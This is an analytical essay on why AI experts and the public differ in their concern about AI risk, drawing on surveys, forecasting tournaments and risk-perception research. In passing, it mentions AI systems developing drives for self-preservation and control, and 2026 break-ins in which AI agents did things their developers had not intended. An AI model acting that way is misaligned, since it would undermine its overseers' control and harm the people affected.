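Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI seek out the research. Safety researchers know the safety terms because of their jobs, and they were also by far the most worried group, so they alone could produce much of the correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about AI.

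An experiment in the same survey could have helped to separate these explanations. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings didn't clearly raise it more than the news article did. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts are calm only because they haven't heard the arguments. However, five minutes is too short to learn the literature, and only 87 experts reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text. The Harvard discussion of AI risk did raise newcomers' estimates, though its audience had chosen to come.

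Experts can also know an argument without knowing its name. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term for this idea.

Grace and colleagues found a similar relationship in their much larger sample. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. The cause is just as uncertain here, because worry can also lead people to think more about a subject. Still, the 5% figure shows that even researchers who had hardly considered the question did not dismiss the danger.

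Researchers often blame ignorance for the public's fears, too. In the 2023 survey, about 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field, in turn, suggests that researchers are calm because they don't know the safety research. Both explanations suit the people who offer them, because they imply that anyone who knew more would agree.

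### Who answers expert surveys

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team could reach took part in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts contrasts this with 4% for the London survey, but the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers the London team analysed. The completion rates were about 14% for Grace's survey and 5% for the London survey.

In principle, rates this low leave almost anything possible. In the 2023 survey, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who did not respond would have given a lower figure, the share among all the researchers contacted would be

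0.15 × 58% ≈ 9%

and if they would all have given at least 5%, it would be

9% + 85% = 94%.

The true share is probably far from both extremes, because a low response rate distorts an average only if people's opinions are related to whether they answer. Grace's team tried to prevent such a link by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by offering $50, which gave unconcerned researchers a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

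AI safety specialists were probably keener than others to respond, but only 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if these were all safety specialists who gave the highest estimates of extinction risk, removing them would leave the median at 5%, because the answer at the 45th percentile was also 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought.

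Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. Some of the gaps that did exist may have made the results less alarming. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

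Some conclusions do not depend on the response rate. Roughly 1,560 published AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, regardless of what non-respondents think. Non-response also cannot easily explain the differences between wordings, because each participant saw a randomly assigned version.

Field's survey is more vulnerable to selection bias. About 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the research. The safety researchers hardly affect the averages, because they were only about 9% of the sample. For example, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if all the safety researchers agreed, leaving them out would lower the figure only to about 75%.

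Recruiting through a safety network is a bigger problem for the correlation between knowledge and concern. If a fellowship supplies respondents who are high in both, the sample will show a correlation even if there is none among other experts. The academics who replied may also have been unusually interested in safety, and leaving out the fellows does not correct for that.

### The forecasting tournament

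An unbiased sample of experts could still be wrong. One way to test their judgment is to compare their forecasts with what happens, and with the forecasts of people without special knowledge of the subject. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this between June and October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats.

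The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The specialists were also more pessimistic about AI in particular, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Although participants had incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed its views much over four months of discussion.

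At least one group must therefore have judged badly, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Specialists may have entered their fields because they were already worried. Superforecasters may rely too heavily on the assumption that the world rarely changes dramatically, even though that assumption works well on most questions.

The tournament also included short-term questions, 38 of which now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows concern benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

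| Actual outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists did better on all four results, but this is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Rapid progress in language models was behind all four, so anyone who guessed right about that would have done well on each.

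Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of insurance underwriters with students that experts judge better than lay people. But the superforecasters lacked the specialists' expertise, so the advantage may come from skill at forecasting. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue.

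Other results suggest that forecasters learn from their mistakes at different speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress two years in a row, while machine-learning researchers gave more realistic probabilities in the second year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that by 2025 a different group of forecasters was about right on benchmarks, but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

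Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

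Experts and superforecasters may both still be underestimating AI progress. The survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

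The same survey shows that people can expect similar progress in AI and still disagree about whether its effects will be good. Superforecasters and experts gave similar dates for AGI (medians of 2047 and 2050), but 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

### Why good short-term forecasts reveal little about catastrophe

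Forecasters' accuracy on AI benchmarks gives little reason to prefer one estimate of extinction risk over another. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result for timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later.

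One reason is that both optimists and pessimists expect most years to pass without a catastrophe. Take the tournament's two median estimates of extinction between 2022 and 2100, and suppose that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving the first four years is then

6% estimate: 0.94^(4/78) ≈ 99.68%

1% estimate: 0.99^(4/78) ≈ 99.95%

Four quiet years therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of about 1.003 to 1, which is practically no evidence at all.

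Benchmarks also test only one step in the argument for catastrophe. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, AI must become very capable and people must then fail to control it. A sceptic might give the first step a 40% chance, and the second a 1% chance if the first happens, for a total of 0.4%. Rapid progress might persuade the sceptic to raise the 40% to 100%, but the total would then be only 1%. Someone whose estimate is 10% must disagree with the sceptic mainly about the second step, and scores on mathematics tests cannot settle that disagreement. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are more relevant, because they involved AI systems doing things that their developers had not intended.

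AI researchers seem to have estimated when AI will surpass people separately from how likely it is to cause extinction. In the 2022 survey, they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but their median estimates of extinction risk did not change.

### Employers and funders

People who earn a living from AI have a reason to believe that it is safe, and Sjöberg found that earlier experts played down the risks they managed themselves. In the 2023 survey, though, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome, 12.75% compared with 10% for academics. Working for a company may raise researchers' hopes without lowering their fears, or hopeful researchers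 may be more likely to join one.

In the London survey, 7% of researchers in companies named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of the others. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that almost no company researchers named AI's effect on the environment, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations. Commercial interest might explain why company researchers rarely named the environment, but it should also make them less willing to complain about hype. A slightly larger share of company researchers worried about jobs (9% against 7%), but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

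In Field's survey, opinion differed much more by speciality than by employer. On a five-point scale, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Safety researchers also have a stake in the question, since their work would lose much of its point if the danger were imaginary. But the survey included at most about ten of them, and self-selection could also explain their concern.

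Money can also influence the people who run surveys. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI safety, funded the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. It adds that much of the money went to participants to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results as a favour to the funder.

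This answers the charge of deliberate distortion well, but interests can also affect which questions people think are worth asking. An organisation that focuses on existential risk asked researchers for probabilities of extinction, and the answers made alarming headlines. Social scientists who think the public debate gives too much space to extreme threats asked researchers for their one main worry, and few named existential risk. Each team could get a result that suited its outlook without biasing anyone's answers.

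### Closeness and certainty

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that people one step away from building a technology, such as managers who rely on it, are the most confident in it. On this account, the people who build it have more doubts because they know its weak points, and outsiders also have more doubts than the managers.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support this idea, and say that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their survey is weak evidence for that. It found that researchers have many different worries, but each researcher could still feel certain of their own views. On one question, about using creators' work to train AI, the researchers seemed less uncertain than the British public, because far fewer of them answered "don't know".

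A proper test would compare researchers with people one step away, such as executives who sell AI products or civil servants who buy them. If the idea holds for AI, experts recruited at business conferences, as some of Pew's were, should express more confidence than the people who train the models.

People who work closely with a technology do not always see its flaws. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. The producers and users of knowledge were also hard to separate. In AI, too, an engineer who trains one part of a model relies on other people's work for the rest, and a nurse who uses the finished system every day may notice failures that the engineer never sees.

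## Trust, values and who bears the harm

Two people can know the same facts about AI, picture the same disaster and still disagree about how dangerous it is. They may trust different institutions, have different things to lose, or disagree about which risks are acceptable to impose on others.

### Distrust of AI companies

Few people can check for themselves whether an AI system is safe, so most have to rely on those who build or regulate it, and many are unwilling to. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that found more concern about misuse than about autonomous agents also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is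 safe.

People who trust those managing a hazard generally see less risk in it, but the link is modest. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, had 1,070 students and online workers rate 33 hazards, which ranged from bicycles to nuclear weapons but did not include AI. Across people, trust in the authorities correlated with perceived risk at −0.22, so trust accounts for about 5% of the differences in how much risk people saw.

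When Pauer and colleagues repeated a study from 2000, they found that trust predicted perceived risk slightly better when people felt they knew a lot about a hazard. In the original study, 90 students relied on trust only for hazards they knew little about. That result is the basis for a popular theory that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge, which implies that trust should matter more to the public than to AI experts. In an exploratory analysis they had not planned in advance, Pauer and colleagues also found a tiny effect suggesting that trust matters more when people lack control over a hazard. This could apply to AI, since 59% of American adults and 46% of experts told Pew that they had little or no control over AI's use in their lives.

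Distrust may make a technology seem dangerous, or people who already dislike a technology may distrust anyone who defends it. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared these explanations using three sets of data on British attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food, and the results favoured the second. People's trust in regulators seemed to reflect how acceptable they found GM food, and one general feeling accounted for much of the overlap between trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (2018) also found that trust in institutions had only a minor influence on whether British adults accepted GM food, while emotional dislike and beliefs about the sanctity of food mattered much more.

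Surveys like these cannot prove whether trust or the general feeling about AI comes first. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes from a review of the research that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and calls for experiments. The two accounts make different predictions for AI. If trust comes first, news that independent auditors are inspecting AI companies should make AI seem less risky even to people who dislike it. If the general feeling comes first, news of a drug discovered with AI should raise trust in the companies' leaders, even though the drug is no evidence of their honesty.

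Distrust of companies explains little of the gap between experts and the public, because the experts share it. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies was only four percentage points higher among the public than among experts, while the share more concerned than excited about AI was 36 points higher.

Distrust of AI companies doesn't obviously explain the public's ranking either. Preventing AI agents from going rogue depends heavily on the companies' own safeguards, so people who fear AI because they distrust the companies should fear rogue agents more than human misuse. Quinnipiac's respondents feared human misuse more. But they were asked about "humans" in general, and some may have been thinking of the companies' leaders.

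Trust may be easier to lose than to win. Slovic found in 1993 that bad news about nuclear energy affected people's trust much more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) started from this result in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*. If AI is similar, a break-in by one company's AI agents would reduce trust in the industry more than a year without incidents would increase it.

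### Who stands to lose a job

The public worries much more than experts about AI job losses. There is only weak evidence that people with more to lose worry more, which is surprising because an obvious explanation for the gap is that experts have safer careers.

In the Annenberg surveys, twice as many American adults expected AI to harm employment as were worried about their own job or hours, so at least half of those who expected harm were not worried about their own work. (The two questions came from surveys a few months apart.)

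Americans over 65 were also more likely to worry about AI than those under 30, even though most of the older group have retired and the younger group have nearly their whole careers ahead of them. McClain and colleagues report that 59% of the older group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of the younger group. The question covered AI in general, so older people may have been thinking of fraud or loneliness instead of work.

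Comparing men and women avoids that problem. Among Pew's experts, 81% of men and 64% of women expected AI to benefit them personally, as did 31% of men and 18% of women in the public. If personal prospects drove concern about jobs, women should have been noticeably more concerned than men. But McClain and colleagues found that male and female experts felt much the same about job losses, and that most differences between men and women in the public were minimal.

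In *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), Rakesh Kochhar of Pew counted jobs as "exposed" if AI could either replace or assist with their most important activities. Workers in information and technology were among the more exposed, but 32% thought AI would help them more than hurt them, and only 11% thought the opposite. Programmers may well answer differently now that AI can do much more of their work.

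People can also worry about job losses for the sake of their children, their neighbours or the country. Similarly, political scientists have found that voters often respond more to the national economy than to their own finances.

Experts may still be calm because they feel secure in their own jobs, even if job insecurity doesn't explain why the public worries. The best evidence is the German rating study, whose experts felt fairly secure in their careers. They largely agreed with the public about how risky widespread job losses were, but disagreed about whether such losses would be bad. Feeling secure does not seem to have made the risk look smaller to them, though it may have made it easier for them to see an upside.

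### Men, women and race

AI experts are also mostly men, and men tend to rate many risks lower than women do. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of about 1,500 Americans who rated 25 hazards. White men gave consistently lower risk ratings than white women or people of other races, a pattern now called the white male effect. It came mainly from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks very low. These men were richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than the other respondents. Biology is a poor explanation, because men and women who were not white gave similar ratings.

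Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues including Slovic proposed a cultural explanation in 2007. In their theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept factual claims that fit the way of life they share with their peers and resist claims that threaten it. A man who owes his status to industry has a reason to doubt that industry is dangerous. In their survey of about 1,800 Americans, the white men who dismissed environmental risks were mainly those who favoured social hierarchy and individualism.

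Attitudes to AI fit the white male effect by sex but not by race. Women are more wary of AI than men in Pew's surveys, and Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found the same in Australia. But white Americans were the most concerned racial group. According to McClain and colleagues, 54% of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of Black and Hispanic adults and 28% of English-speaking Asian adults. Pew did not publish figures by race and sex together, so white men could still differ from white women.

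Opinions about AI also did not divide neatly by politics. In August 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in AI companies. A political divide could still develop. In a nanotechnology experiment that Kahan and colleagues published in 2009, people with different cultural values held similar views at first but disagreed more after reading balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits.

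Men and women differ more in their views of AI among experts than among the public. In Pew's surveys, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, a gap of 27 points. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did, a gap of 10 points. Expertise evidently doesn't bring men and women to the same view, though part of the gap among experts may arise because they work in different specialities.

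The female experts were far more worried than the male experts about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. Among the London researchers, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups. One likely reason is that people notice harms to people like themselves. In Pew's survey, 27% of female experts thought AI's designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts.

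There is little sign of this pattern among people who don't work on AI. In the data from *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 46% of the people who named bias as a risk of AI, 54% of those who named job displacement, 56% of those who named terrorism and 51% of those who named loss of human agency. Because these shares are all close to half, sex can have only a small effect on how the public ranks job displacement, misuse and misalignment.

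### How much of the gap is demographic

Men made up 74% of Pew's expert sample. Neither Pew nor the London team adjusted its comparison with the public for sex, but Pew's figures allow a rough estimate. The table recalculates the public's answers as if the public had the same mix of men and women as the experts, then the same ages, then the same racial mix. For example, the sex adjustment for concern is

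(0.74 × 46% + 0.21 × 55%) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 48%

where 46% and 55% are the figures for men and women in the public.

| | More concerned than excited | Expect AI to be good for the US |
|---|---|---|
| Public, as published | 51% | 17% |
| With the experts' mix of men and women | 48% | 20% |
| With the experts' ages | 45% | 18% |
| With the experts' racial mix | 39% | 24% |
| Experts | 15% | 56% |

Sex alone explains about three points of either gap, or somewhat more if the calculation is done the other way round. If half of the experts had been women, about 50% of all experts would have expected AI to be good for the country, which would narrow that 39-point gap by six or seven points. Even female experts were more positive than men in the public (36% against 22%).

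Adjusting for race has a larger effect because half of the experts were Asian, and Asian adults in the public were much less concerned than others. This adjustment is also the least reliable, because Pew's figures for Asian adults represent only English speakers, who may have little in common with Asian AI researchers.

The three adjustments overlap, since a young Asian man counts in all of them. Simply adding them up accounts for 21 of the 36 points between experts and the public on concern, and 11 of the 39 on AI's effect on the country. Demographics could therefore explain a good part of the experts' lower concern, but much less of their optimism. Education might explain more, but Pew's published tables do not break the answers down by education.

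Adjusting for sex barely changes the gap between experts and the public on job losses. Expert men and women were about equally concerned, so an expert panel with equal numbers of each would still be about 31 points less concerned than the public.

### How much risk is acceptable

People who agree about the size of a risk can disagree about whether to take it. Ruth, the bookkeeper, and an AI researcher both give misalignment a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose Ruth would accept a chance of no more than 0.1%, while the researcher would accept 10% because AI might cure most diseases. Ruth would then want to stop, and the researcher would want to go on. A sceptic who puts the chance at only 0.5% but shares Ruth's limit would also want to stop.

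In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public gave a major AI disaster a much lower probability than the experts did, although polls find the public more worried about AI. A difference in risk tolerance could explain this, since people who will accept very little risk can be more alarmed by a small probability than others are by a larger one.

The Australian survey tried to measure how much risk from AI people would tolerate. Noetel, one of its researchers, reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. From these forecasts, Noetel calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as flying, and compares the risk to five large airliners crashing every day.

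Flying kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many would be about 600,000. Forecasters expect that AI will probably cause no catastrophe, but they see a small chance of an enormous one. The 600,000 is an average over those possibilities, not a toll they expect every year. Someone who dreads catastrophes may consider the AI risk worse than daily plane crashes that kill the same number on average, because an airline disaster leaves most of the world able to recover.

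The aviation standard is also ambiguous. The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million. If the same limit applied to every conversation with a chatbot, a service with a billion conversations a day could cause about 33 deaths a day, or about 12,000 a year. If the limit applied instead to total deaths, it would be 150 a year. The 94% agreed that AI should be very safe, but probably few of them had a specific number in mind.

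The survey's trade-off questions are more informative. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI would solve climate change and extend lives by 20 years. That half would reject AI development even at the forecasters' lowest estimate of the risk, so persuading them that the pessimists are wrong would not win their support.

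How much risk people accept normally depends on what they get for it. In the simplest calculation, a gamble is worth taking if

chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe < benefit

so someone who expects twice the benefit should tolerate twice the risk. Since AI experts expect much larger benefits than the public does, they could accept more risk without being any more reckless. The Australian question removes some of this difference by stating the benefits, though respondents may not have believed in them.

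Answers may also depend on how clearly respondents picture what caution could lose them. In *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a discussion of an earlier survey, one of its authors says they do not know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had made the trade-offs more obvious. A ten-year delay may seem a small loss until a respondent thinks of a relative who might have lived with a drug that AI helped to discover.

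### Mistakes or values

When the public's fears don't match expected deaths, governments can try to correct the fears or respect them. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that many such fears are mistakes. People judge risks by vivid examples, and when they feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome is and neglect how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment in which people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Because precautions have their own costs and risks, Sunstein wants experts to estimate the costs and benefits before a government acts on public fear.

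Voice cloning shows the appeal of judging a policy by its effects. Ruth might want to ban the software after a fraudster cloned her brother's voice. An analyst would ask how much fraud a ban would prevent, given that criminals could use foreign software, and how much it would harm people who use the software to speak after losing their voices to illness. If banks could stop most of the fraud by phoning customers back, the ban would be a poor choice, however justified Ruth's anger is.

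Slovic replies that experts' measures also reflect values. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became safer as measured by deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per thousand miners. Both measures are accurate, but a mine owner and a miner's widow have reasons to prefer different ones. Counting expected deaths also gives equal weight to risks people choose and risks others impose on them, and many people have good reason to disagree with that.

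In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and two co-authors argue that people's views of a danger express their views of how society should work. They also argue that experts who dismiss those views as errors are settling political questions without the public.

Their argument is strongest on job displacement. Suppose new software saves 12 million customers $10 a year each and eliminates 1,000 jobs that paid $50,000 a year. The customers gain $120 million and the workers lose $50 million, so the software passes a simple cost–benefit test by $70 million. Someone can accept all of these figures and still object that a few people lose their livelihoods so that many can save $10 a year. Sunstein could answer that the government should use some of the gain to compensate the workers, which is a good answer if the government actually does so.

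But cultural cognition is also a problem for Kahan's side. If values influence what people believe about facts, someone who dislikes large technology companies may overestimate how many jobs AI will destroy. In *Misfearing* (2006), a reply to the review, Sunstein argued that a democracy should respect its citizens' values but need not act on factual mistakes that those values produce. This seems right, and Kahan's own research suggests that such mistakes are common.

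It is much harder to say when the public is mistaken about misalignment. Experts know roughly how many people die in coal mines, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI differ many times over, so there is no agreed figure to correct the public with. Sunstein also makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and thinks governments may reasonably guard against the worst case. He and his critics therefore disagree less about misalignment than about fraud.

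The Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe could be neglecting probability, the error Sunstein describes. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average and gain nearly 20. Accepting the risk is the better choice by that calculation, but it leaves out future generations and everyone who never agreed to the gamble. Asking again with a risk of one in a million would show how many people change their answer when the probability falls. Those who still refused might be neglecting probability, or they might believe that no company has the right to gamble with everyone's life, so a researcher would have to ask them for their reasons.
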